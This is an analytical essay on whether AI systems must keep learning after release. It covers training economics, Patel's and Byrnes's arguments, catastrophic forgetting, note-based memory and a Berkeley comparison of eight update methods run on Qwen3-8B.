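Reed's most ambitious claim is that some data can't be bought, recorded or simulated in advance because they don't exist yet. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge that prices bring together, because it is scattered among millions of people. Reed goes further than Hayek, arguing that people reveal what they want by what they do, and that until they have faced a choice there may be nothing to collect. He says he isn't sure he fully understands the argument, and that others have told him Ludwig von Mises made it first.

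An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much can depend on such details. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to join a new messaging service, and each will join once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other member, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person joins, then the second, then the third, until all 100 are members. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person joins and nobody follows. A forecaster who was right about the other 99 people but thought the second needed only one other member would predict 100 members when the true number is one.

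People may not know their own thresholds until a friend invites them, so a survey would not reliably correct the forecast, but launching the service would. This is the strongest form of Reed's case. It is also a reason to doubt a commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, who thinks a superintelligence could fit a simulation to a small amount of data because a simulation consists of many identical objects that share a few parameters. This works for water, where one description fits every molecule, but much less well for the 100 people, whose differences determine the result.

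However, someone who wants the service to succeed doesn't have to predict what people will do if left alone, because they could pay the second person to join and the other 98 would follow. They would probably have to notice that membership had stalled before they knew whom to pay, but that takes one observation rather than years of practice. Much of what people want is also stable enough to forecast from the past, as supermarkets do when they decide how much milk to order. And the argument applies only where success depends on other people's choices, so it gives no reason to think that an AI system would need a market to learn whether a chip design works or software has a flaw.

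Reed illustrates the point with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plays it rarely and prepares for weeks, but his plans are useless by about the fifth minute, and he expects a superintelligence fresh from the data centre to do no better. But someone who had played 200 times would usually do better against a table of strangers than someone who had played five times. Experience with some people carries over to others, even though the strangers' choices in the next game don't yet exist as data.

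A system might also be deployed without the skills it needs and learn them very fast. Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could develop such a learner, because finding the best learning method would require a wide range of real problems, as it did in evolution. His comparison with evolution can also support the opposite conclusion, because people can learn calculus and air traffic control even though their ancestors were never selected for either. A narrow range of problems can evidently produce a broad learner, though nobody knows whether the games, proofs and programs available in a data centre are a suitable range.

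### The ceiling on human data

Reed sees the need for contact with the world as an obstacle to superhuman AI, but Richard Sutton and David Silver, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, see it as the way to get there. Sutton holds a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Silver, his former doctoral student, led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

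Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at many important ones. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Those data also don't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Human graders' beliefs can further limit what a model learns. If an expert who believes that salt ruins caramel scores cake recipes by reading them, a model trained on those scores will learn to leave the salt out. If the people who eat the cake supply the scores, the model can discover that the expert was wrong. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of score a grounded reward because it measures the consequences of an action. Their examples include exam results, resting heart rate and the strength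 of a material.

Learning from people limits a model less than this suggests. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a condition correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority verdict is then correct 89.6% of the time, so a model that learned from all three could beat each of them without examining a patient. But if the doctors share a mistake, the majority repeats it. Silver and Sutton give a persuasive example of this problem. A system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to make predictions, run experiments and observe the results to get beyond each set of beliefs.

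Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that they describe as the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof went beyond imitation, but all of its experience took place inside a computer. Silver and Sutton count as experience any data an agent produces by interacting with its environment, which can be software. So their paper supports the claim that superhuman skill needs practice, but not the stronger claim that the practice has to happen in the physical or social world.

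Silver and Sutton do think most tasks will require the stronger kind. Earlier systems learned to beat people at Go, poker and StarCraft in simulators with an exact score, but these methods did not carry over to open-ended problems where the goal is hard to define. Silver and Sutton want agents that act in the real world for months or years and learn throughout. A health assistant, for example, might combine heart rate, sleep and activity into a reward and adjust the mixture when its user complains. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they never explain how this would work. If the assistant gets its user up at five to go running, activity improves and sleep suffers, and somebody still has to decide which matters more. A complaint from the user could settle that case, but complaints would help much less when the harm takes years to appear.

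Reed thinks it would be great news if AI had to learn in the world. Silver and Sutton are more guarded, because agents that pursue goals over long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in. But they expect that the time physical experience takes will naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. A new drug still has to go through trials, however quickly an AI system designed it. This limit doesn't apply to a skill like theorem proving, which AlphaProof could practise 100 million times without waiting for anything outside the computer.

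## The view that training supplies the practice in advance

AI companies mostly act as if they could treat much ordinary work like theorem proving. On this view, a system needs practice, but its developer can arrange it before release, pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses. The released model can then be highly capable even though its weights never change again. If this is right, a static threat model leaves out a period of learning, but that learning happens inside a company and ends before anyone else encounters the system.

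### Whether the companies think continual learning is needed

In August 2025, Transformer reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei has also said that AI may not need continual learning.

Amodei made the second claim in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said training gives a model broad skills, and the context window gives it something like learning on the job, though weaker and shorter-lived. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he was confident they could bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. He saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two,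 but said AI might have all its effects on national security and safety without it.

In another interview that month, he suggested that leaving out continual learning might even be a way to make AI systems safe. An October 2026 opinion piece in Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, explains that fixed weights help because companies test a model before release, and the results apply to the model people use only if it stays the same. The piece still describes released models as static, so Douglas's prediction had not come true by then. It says safety worries are probably the only thing stopping companies from releasing models that keep learning, but it gives no evidence, and forgetting is an obvious alternative explanation.

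Anthropic's latest plans put more weight on AI systems that build their successors than on systems that learn at work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company published before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) calls using AI systems to build their successors "closing the loop" and considers it the core of the business plan. According to his summary, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

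The people making these statements sell models with fixed weights, so their confidence is weak evidence that fixed weights are enough. The economics are a better reason to take the view seriously.

### Spreading the cost

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model, and people use it for 100 billion tasks. Training then costs one cent per task. If a professional's education costs $200,000 and she completes 50,000 tasks in her career, her training costs $4 per task. The model cost 5,000 times as much to train, but each use carries only 1/400 as much of the cost. In general, one use of a model costs

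F/N + c

where F is the cost of training, N is the number of uses and c is the cost of running the model once. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so N can grow while F stays the same. A firm that wants twice as many accountants, by contrast, needs someone to train twice as many people. On training costs alone, the model in the example becomes cheaper than the professional after 250 million tasks.

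A very inefficient learner can therefore still be economical. By Chollet's definition, a system that needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person is not very intelligent, but for its developer the extra practice only raises F, and a large enough N makes that affordable. This reasoning assumes that money can buy the practice, which Reed denies for most tasks.

Anthropic's accounts show its computing costs being spread over more revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent an estimated $1.20 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion over the same period. This computing cost fell from about $1.03 to 36 cents per dollar of revenue, although the total grew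 almost fivefold.

AI companies pay for training repeatedly, because a company that wants to keep its customers is always preparing the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an estimated $2.50 on computing for training, research and its staff's own use of Claude for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Training alone must have cost less than that.

### Building in a skill

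To train a model to make financial forecasts in Excel, a developer starts with an environment, which consists of a task, a copy of the software and a way to score the result. The task might be to forecast a shop's cash flow from two years of invoices. A program could score the result by raising the rent in the finished spreadsheet and checking that the closing balance falls by the right amount.

Experts then write worked examples for the model to imitate. These matter because the model learns nothing from a set of scored attempts that all fail. In the simple method of reinforcement learning described earlier, eight wrong attempts have an average score of zero, so none changes the weights. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight, so it learns nothing from 96% of its sets of eight. If imitating experts raises its success rate to 10%,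 the chance of at least one success rises to 57%.

Progress can be abrupt after that. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?") reports on a September 2026 panel about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. One panellist, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten, said that success on a single task might jump from 0.5% to 90%. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, stressed the stage before reinforcement learning, when developers train a model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He thinks this takes the model about 80% of the way to the level it reaches after reinforcement learning.

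### New releases as slow correction

Retraining can correct mistakes that users find after release, but slowly. If users discover in March that a model misreads a certain kind of invoice, the developer can add such invoices to a training environment and release a better model in June. Until then, every copy repeats the mistake. If the error appears in one use in 10,000 and people use the model 100 million times a day, it happens 10,000 times a day, or 900,000 times in 90 days.

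The interval between releases can be short. Tom's Hardware lists Claude Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's September 2026 models, and in mid-November Mowshowitz's *AI #195* covered its successor, Fable 5.2. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, can update its model Composer much more often. According to O'Neill in Zhang, Cursor tests a new version on internal tasks every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. At that pace, the invoice error would happen only about 2,000 times, assuming the first update fixed it.

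In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside its own product, so it can give all of a smaller model's capacity to that task. Frequent updates are harder for a model that has to stay good at everything. O'Neill said that hundreds of small updates for one company or task make a model lose general skills it learned earlier if the updates train it on examples. Reinforcement learning preserves those skills better because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model also stops improving if developers train it from the same base indefinitely, so they eventually start again with a new one.

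The panellists nevertheless expected the time between model releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, when they would consider continual learning solved. They are probably right about errors that many users share and a developer can score, since a correction within the hour would be hard to distinguish from learning on the job. But even hourly releases would not fix a mistake that the developer never hears about.

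A company can also decide to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model in November 2026 by at least six weeks to improve its security guardrails. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model in research on later models for 14 days after training it.

### A dilemma about built-in skills

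In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that AI companies' purchases of environments to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel did not fit with the belief that human-level AI was close. By human-level AI he means something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless because, like people, they won't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. If models won't soon learn on the job, human-level AI is not near.

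He quotes Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on worked answers from doctors and other experts to the era of expert systems, when programmers hand-coded specialists' knowledge into software. Millidge took the need for this effort as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later. Patel finds a clearer example in robotics. People learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware can already do useful work. But developers still have to visit a thousand homes to collect data on folding laundry, because they have no program that learns as those operators do.

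He expects human-level AI within a decade or two, and thinks that continual learning as good as a person's may take another five to ten years. His standard of 95% of jobs is demanding. A system could fall far short of it and still be better than anyone at breaking into computers, so the second half of the dilemma gives little reassurance about danger.

When Patel raised the problem in their interview, Amodei answered that Anthropic does not build environments in order to cover every skill. He compared them with the text used in pretraining. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow range of fiction and performed poorly on other writing. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the web, and it could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them, which nobody had taught it to do. If practice in environments works the same way, it may be how models become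 able to learn on the job, so it isn't pointless even if they will soon do that. This is a good answer to the first half of the dilemma, provided that skills trained in environments carry over that widely.

### Handing the problem to automated researchers

Some of Patel's opponents accept that current models learn badly on the job. They want to use current methods to build a superhuman AI researcher, then have a million copies of it discover a better way to learn. Patel compares this to a firm that loses money on every sale but expects to make it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that a researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also thinks that companies that train models to make slides must expect them to remain poor learners, since AI research doesn't require being good at PowerPoint.

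The point about PowerPoint is weak, because a company can sell the slides to pay for the research. The comparison with a child is not decisive either, because evolution produced children without being able to learn as they do, although it needed an enormous number of trials. A million automated researchers could also run a great many trials, but they would need a reliable way to tell which learning methods were better, and that may be hard to find. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* supports Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who makes the case for self-improving AI, but the post also warns that AI systems in charge of AI research would by default concentrate on what they can measure. How well a system would adapt to an unfamiliar job is difficult to measure inside a data centre.

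Evidence from AI companies shows that research is getting faster, but not whether it will produce a better learner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though its systems cannot yet design their own successors unaided. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that the company is developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is consistent with a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. On the panel in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he said that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive,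 because its poor judgement and failure to check its own work slow the whole process.

### Jobs with other limits

Schulman's remark also suggests that the inability to learn on the job may not be what holds models back in many kinds of work. Amodei makes this argument about programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, but Claude can read the code into its context window and start work. He told Patel that users seldom complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company.

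Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. When he asks models to choose the best clips from a transcript, they do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he cannot coach them as he would an employee. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei thought that a future system could study the old interviews and the edit history, read the audience's comments and ask the staff questions. He thought the obstacle was models' poor skill at using a computer, and scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

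Both could be right about different jobs. Better general skills may be enough where past work records what a newcomer needs to know, as long as a model can make good use of long texts and notes. But some knowledge, such as an editor's unspoken reasons for cutting a joke, may not be in any record. Models with such gaps could still have very large effects, and Transformer quotes Mowshowitz's view that models "stuck without continual learning" at roughly their current level could transform the world.

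### The first day in a new job

The hardest cases for this view are skills that only a few people need. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in the use of browsers and other common tools, which a developer can do once for everyone. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that it would not be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

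The formula F/N + c shows when he is right. Suppose building an environment and training a model in it costs $100,000, while a new technician learns to recognise the cells in two days, at a cost of $500.

| Skill | Cost of learning | Uses | Learning cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser, built into a model | $100,000 | 10 million | $0.01 |
| One laboratory's slides, built into a model | $100,000 | 5,000 | $20.00 |
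| One laboratory's slides, learned by a technician | $500 | 5,000 | $0.10 |

The laboratory also has to pay the technician for her work. If her time costs $2 a slide and the model costs 2 cents a slide to run, training the model is worthwhile once it costs less than about $10,400. Patel's objection therefore depends on the price of training, which automation could lower. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram, a company that works on memory for AI systems, proposes applying the leading developers' training methods to each company's own material. Engram has a commercial interest in this idea, but it is plausible. If AI systems could write an environment and train a model in it for $1,000, the laboratory's model would cost 22 cents a slide including training, about a tenth of the technician's cost.

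Cheap environments would extend built-in skill to many more jobs, but they would not make a system good from the first day at a job nobody had prepared it for. Before the model can practise on the laboratory's slides, someone has to say which dots are macrophages, and perhaps only the biologist knows. She might have to label several hundred for the model, whereas she could tell the technician that this stain makes debris look grainy and leave her to apply the advice. If the laboratory changes its stain, the model may need a new set of labels, when another sentence may be enough for the technician. Patel thinks that workers do a hundred things a day that depend on this kind of judgement and context, and that these things differ from one day to the next. Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, arguing that the world is so much more complex than any simulator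 that a system must keep updating what it has learned.

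## The view that a competent system must go on learning

Sutton's claim applies well beyond one laboratory's slides. If he is right, fixed weights limit what any system can do in the world, however much practice it had before release. A static threat model would then be wrong mainly about long operations. It might correctly describe a system's first hour but not its sixth month, by which time the system would have encountered much that its training left out.

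### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel (2025) argues that it is hard to get humanlike work out of language models because they lack some basic abilities, mainly the ability to learn on the job. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as human-level AI.) He drew this conclusion from building small tools to help produce his podcast, on which he had probably spent over a hundred hours. He disagrees with some people who say that today's AI would change the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped, and that big companies have been slow to use it only because their managers are set in their ways.

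A new employee can overtake a model that starts out ahead of her. Suppose the model gets 70% of an editor's tasks right and never improves. The employee gets only 50% right at first, but with feedback she cuts her error rate by a tenth each week. She overtakes the model in the fifth week, and after six months she gets about 97% right.

Patel's evidence was one person's experience with the models of early 2025. Over the next year, Anthropic's half-yearly revenue grew fourteenfold while the weights of its released models stayed fixed, so customers evidently get a good deal of work from systems that don't learn on the job. But this doesn't show that such systems can take over whole jobs, which is Patel's standard.

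TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of a July 2025 interview, reports that Patel doubts longer context windows can solve the problem. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion makes the text 500 times longer and requires 250,000 times as many comparisons. But a billion tokens may be more than most jobs need. Someone who reads, hears and writes 40,000 tokens a day gets through 10 million in a working year, which is five times as long as 2 million and requires 25 times as many comparisons.

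He also thinks that solving the problem would have drastic effects. Copies of a model that could learn on the job might work as accountants, programmers and researchers at once and combine what they learned, which he thinks would amount to superintelligence. Ten thousand copies working around the clock would gain 240,000 hours of experience a day, or about 120 years of full-time human work. Much of that experience would be repetitive, and someone would have to merge the lessons without damaging the model. Still, such a system could become superhuman through use, even if it reasoned no better than a person at the start. Patel therefore describes himself, in the subtitle of his December 2025 essay, as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

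### Copying what a learner does

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in March 2026 that training language models to imitate people won't give the models the human ability to keep learning. His examples of real continual learning are the human brain, AlphaZero, and the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has a rule that permanently changes its weights after experience, and each can start from almost nothing, become an expert, and find strategies that nobody showed it.

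1. A deep Q network begins with random weights and plays the game Breakout badly. Its update rule keeps changing the weights, and after a million rounds it plays well.
2. Someone trains a transformer to predict the network's moves over this whole history, then freezes the transformer and lets it choose moves itself.
3. To keep improving for another ten million moves, the frozen transformer would have to work out how the update rule would have changed the network's weights. It would have to do this in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads, because its own weights no longer change.
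4. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the update rule and run it. Real training only finds the transformer whose behaviour comes closest to the record, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that transformer to contain a second, quite different learning algorithm that works over millions of steps.
5. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps and change real weights. Whoever does that is running the algorithm and no longer imitating it.

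In Byrnes's example, a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because plenty of people have written at both levels. But it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would also let it imitate someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. His post leaves open how much today's models depend on imitation and how much on reinforcement learning, though he wrote in the comments that he thinks they depend mainly on imitation. He doubts that anyone can turn post-training into real continual learning, but he doesn't argue for that in the post. When a reader objected that released models have also had reinforcement learning, he admitted that he had been a bit sloppy.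 He added that step 5, if correct, supports the stronger claim that no kind of training can teach a frozen model to learn in this way.

The stronger claim doesn't hold in simple cases. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a learner that chooses among slot machines and gradually finds the best one. The training records lasted 50 steps, but the frozen network went on learning successfully until step 100. This was a quick home-made experiment, but the result isn't surprising, because such a learner only has to remember how often it has tried each machine and what the machine paid on average. Ten machines therefore require only twenty numbers, which fit easily into a network's activations. A deep Q network stores what it has learned in far more than twenty weights. *Learning without training* covers a case between these two, showing that examples in context can have the effect of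 one step of gradient descent. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a small number of such steps.

Some published papers claim more, but he thinks they confuse learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat the last opponent in a video game, then does it in five minutes, has learned the friend's strategy but not how to discover one. To distinguish the two, he suggests that researchers stop recording the teacher while it is still improving, train the imitator on that record, and see whether the imitator goes on to do better than anything it saw. A reader who offered one paper as a counterexample withdrew the claim after rereading its graph.

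### What changes after release

Even a perfect copy of a skilled worker would gradually go out of date. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems built with reinforcement learning should therefore never stop learning. They make an exception for cases like checkers, where a program has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, in which a system cannot reach the best possible behaviour with its limited capacity and time, but still gets a score for what it does after release. They list four reasons why such a system meets things it has not prepared for:

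- Its own actions change its surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes what its users want to watch.
- The surroundings change by themselves, as machines wear out, seasons pass and markets move.
- The goal changes, because the people in charge set new priorities or safety rules.
- Something happens that the training never contained, including rare disasters that the system treats as impossible.

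In a small simulation, friction built up in the joint of a pendulum. A controller with fixed weights eventually failed, while one that kept learning continued to work.

They anticipate the reply that companies already retrain their models. They accept that regular retraining counts as learning, and object only that people decide when it happens and what it covers. This concession limits their conclusion. The four reasons show that learning has to continue somewhere, but it could continue at the developer, as it does now, and reach the copies in use through new releases. How much the delay between releases matters depends on how fast the relevant facts change. A model that is three months out of date can still do most bookkeeping, but would be of little use to someone who trades shares by the hour.

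*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a three-part design that would remove the developer from this process. System A learns by watching and predicting, as language models do in pretraining. System B learns by acting, and System M controls which of them learns from what, and when. Systems A and B make up for each other's weaknesses, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*: observation provides plenty of data but can't separate cause from correlation, while action can separate them but takes an enormous number of attempts.

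System M would stay fixed during a system's life. Its makers would develop it beforehand by simulating millions of lifetimes and keeping the versions that learned quickly in varied and unpredictable worlds. So this plan also relies on practice before release, but the skill practised is learning itself. The plan would need simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour that run faster than real time, and The Indian Express reports that the researchers consider the obstacles large. Byrnes argues that searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that people mostly use it to set a handful of adjustable numbers. Fixing most of the structure in advance, as this design does, makes the search smaller, but it would still take a lot of computation.

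### Why new training damages old skills

The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. We can see how it happens by adding a second weight, v, to the yards-and-feet model, which now multiplies yards by w and metres by w + v. After training on yards, w is 3 and v is 0. Suppose someone then trains the model on metres alone, where the right multiplier is 3.28. The error depends only on the sum of the two weights, so gradient descent changes both equally and stops at w = 3.14 and v = 0.14. The model now converts metres correctly, but it turns 7 yards into about 22 feet instead of 21.

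The model could have handled both tasks, since w = 3 and v = 0.28 would have given the right answer on every example. It lost the old skill because the new training included no examples of the old task to keep w from changing. Mixing some yard examples into the new training, a method called replay, leads the model to the right values.

Hou and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. In one study they survey, repeated fine-tuning eroded language models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and larger models suffered more damage across the range tested, from 1 to 7 billion weights. Another study found that repeated fine-tuning also eroded safety training. But some of the loss was spurious forgetting, in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it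 to the task. In a further study, which combined a little replay with a carefully chosen schedule of step sizes, models of up to 10 billion weights absorbed large amounts of new text with almost no loss.

Forgetting therefore seems manageable for a developer with the old training data and plenty of computing power. It is harder to avoid when a single copy of a model learns alone from one customer's work, which is the situation Patel has in mind.

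### Systems that already learn from use

A few commercial systems do update their weights using data gathered after release, and Behdin and colleagues describe two. Cursor Tab, from the company that makes Composer, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on users' reactions to its suggestions and releases new versions throughout the day, with each cycle taking one and a half to two hours. The cycle has to be short because the training method requires data from the current version. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

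The ride-hailing company Lyft went further in 2021, with a system for matching drivers and passengers that revises its estimates as the results of matches come in. The system also alters its own surroundings, because every match moves a driver across town and so changes the next decision. Lyft's engineers credited it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year, but wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran long trials before using it everywhere.

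Cursor Tab resembles Patel's pooled learner on a very small scale, since one model learns from many users and every user gets the result. However, its weights are still fixed between updates, and each two-hour cycle covers about 33 million of its 400 million daily requests. Both systems do one narrow task and get a clear score soon afterwards, and they show that learning from use can be worthwhile under those conditions. By contrast, an assistant that advises a firm on whether to open a second factory gets only one result, years later.

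### Notes in place of new weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay for AI safety readers, argues that most practical uses don't require changes to the weights. Instead, when a model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories that it will always see, such as that the company prefers German, and detailed documentation that it can look up when necessary. Programmers already work this way with Claude, but the results are mediocre, which the essay attributes to models still being bad at writing and using notes. A model has to guess what information a fresh copy of itself will lack, and it has to recognise when a stored note is irrelevant. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up a stored remark about apples where it didn't belong.

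The essay estimates how long such a system could run before its memories filled up. If the context window holds 1 million tokens and a task needs 500,000, then 500,000 are left for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. By then a new model may be out, with a longer window and better at compressing the memories passed on to it. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. The essay presents these numbers as invented, but they suggest that storage is not the main difficulty.

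Developers could also train models to take better notes. The essay proposes having a model write notes after finishing a task, then giving them to fresh copies working on other tasks. The model would be rewarded for how well those copies do, with a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first and 10% quite different, so that the copies learn when to ignore a note. The essay offers this only as a sketch, without an experiment to test it. According to the essay, notes also only give a model the right information, and greater intelligence has to wait for the next release.

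Byrnes would say that this leaves out most of what matters. He distinguishes information from knowledge, and thinks no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. He imagines giving Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, a database containing a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a rule about eye safety but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a beam is. He would have to study for years before the database was any use to him, and in that time his brain would change.

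Unlike Grog, a language model already understands what a laser is, because its training covered lasers. Byrnes accepts this and says his point applies to fields that don't exist yet. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about most office work, because a firm's procedures are mostly familiar ideas in a new arrangement, and notes can record the arrangement.

The main dispute is over new concepts. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a model can overcome the limits of its fixed weights by writing down partial results, reading them back and building on them, so its reasoning can run to any length. Byrnes replied that this writing is just more text in the context window. For each new token, the model has to make sense of everything from the beginning in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If a concept rests on several others that the weights don't contain, he thinks there are too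 few layers to work them all out. The reader thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it could grasp a new idea almost at once. He agreed that current models do this badly, but suspected that automating AI research might not require many new concepts.

Both men reasoned from how transformers work, without testing the question experimentally. Byrnes is right that rereading a note takes computation and that a note can be useless to someone who lacks the background. But he hasn't shown that models have too few layers for any particular concept, and a model with a hundred layers may have room for quite a few concepts that build on one another.

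### Eight update methods on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the most direct comparison so far of notes with weight changes. Its researchers, most of them at Berkeley, think their field has focused too much on forgetting. They define continual learning as becoming more competent while the world changes. They tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

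| Family | Methods | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | GEPA, ACE | The instructions, or a playbook of notes, placed before each task |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small add-on to a frozen model, or temporary weight changes that last for one input |

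SFT trains the model to imitate correct answers. SDFT does the same but uses the model's previous version as a teacher, which keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was before. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, like the simple reinforcement learning described earlier. SDPO trains the model to prefer the better of its own answers.

The model goes through a series of K stages. A method may change whatever it likes between stages, and after each one the researchers test the model on all of them. Write R(i, j) for the score on stage j after training on stage i, with i = 0 for the untrained model. Two averages summarise the results:

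backward transfer = [sum of R(K, k) − R(k, k) for k = 1 to K − 1] / (K − 1)

forward transfer = [sum of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) for k = 2 to K] / (K − 1)

Backward transfer measures how later training affected earlier skills, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with later stages. Here is an invented case with three stages.

| Tested after | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
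|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Stage 1 | 60% | 34% | 50% |
| Stage 2 | 55% | 65% | 54% |
| Stage 3 | 48% | 52% | 70% |

The model scored 60% on the first task just after learning it and 48% at the end, a loss of 12 points. It lost 13 points on the second, so backward transfer, the average of these changes, is −12.5 points. Its score on the second task rose 4 points before it trained on that task, and the same happened with the third, so forward transfer is +4 points. Even so, it ended above its untrained score on every task, which shows that a model can forget a good deal and still be better off.

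In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. ACE followed the same pattern, a little less severely. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they began. Scores for the two compression methods mostly stayed flat or fell. But each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of GEPA's loss may therefore be spurious forgetting, in which the new instructions displaced the line about format but the model's ability to answer finance questions was unchanged.

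The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method would learn these without affecting what the model knew about unchanged facts. GEPA learned the most, scoring 0.24 out of 1 on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also had an advantage, because its optimiser was rewarded on the same changed facts used for testing. SDFT did worst on unchanged facts, where its score fell from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the best of the methods that change the model's weights, though its average gain was only 1.6 points.

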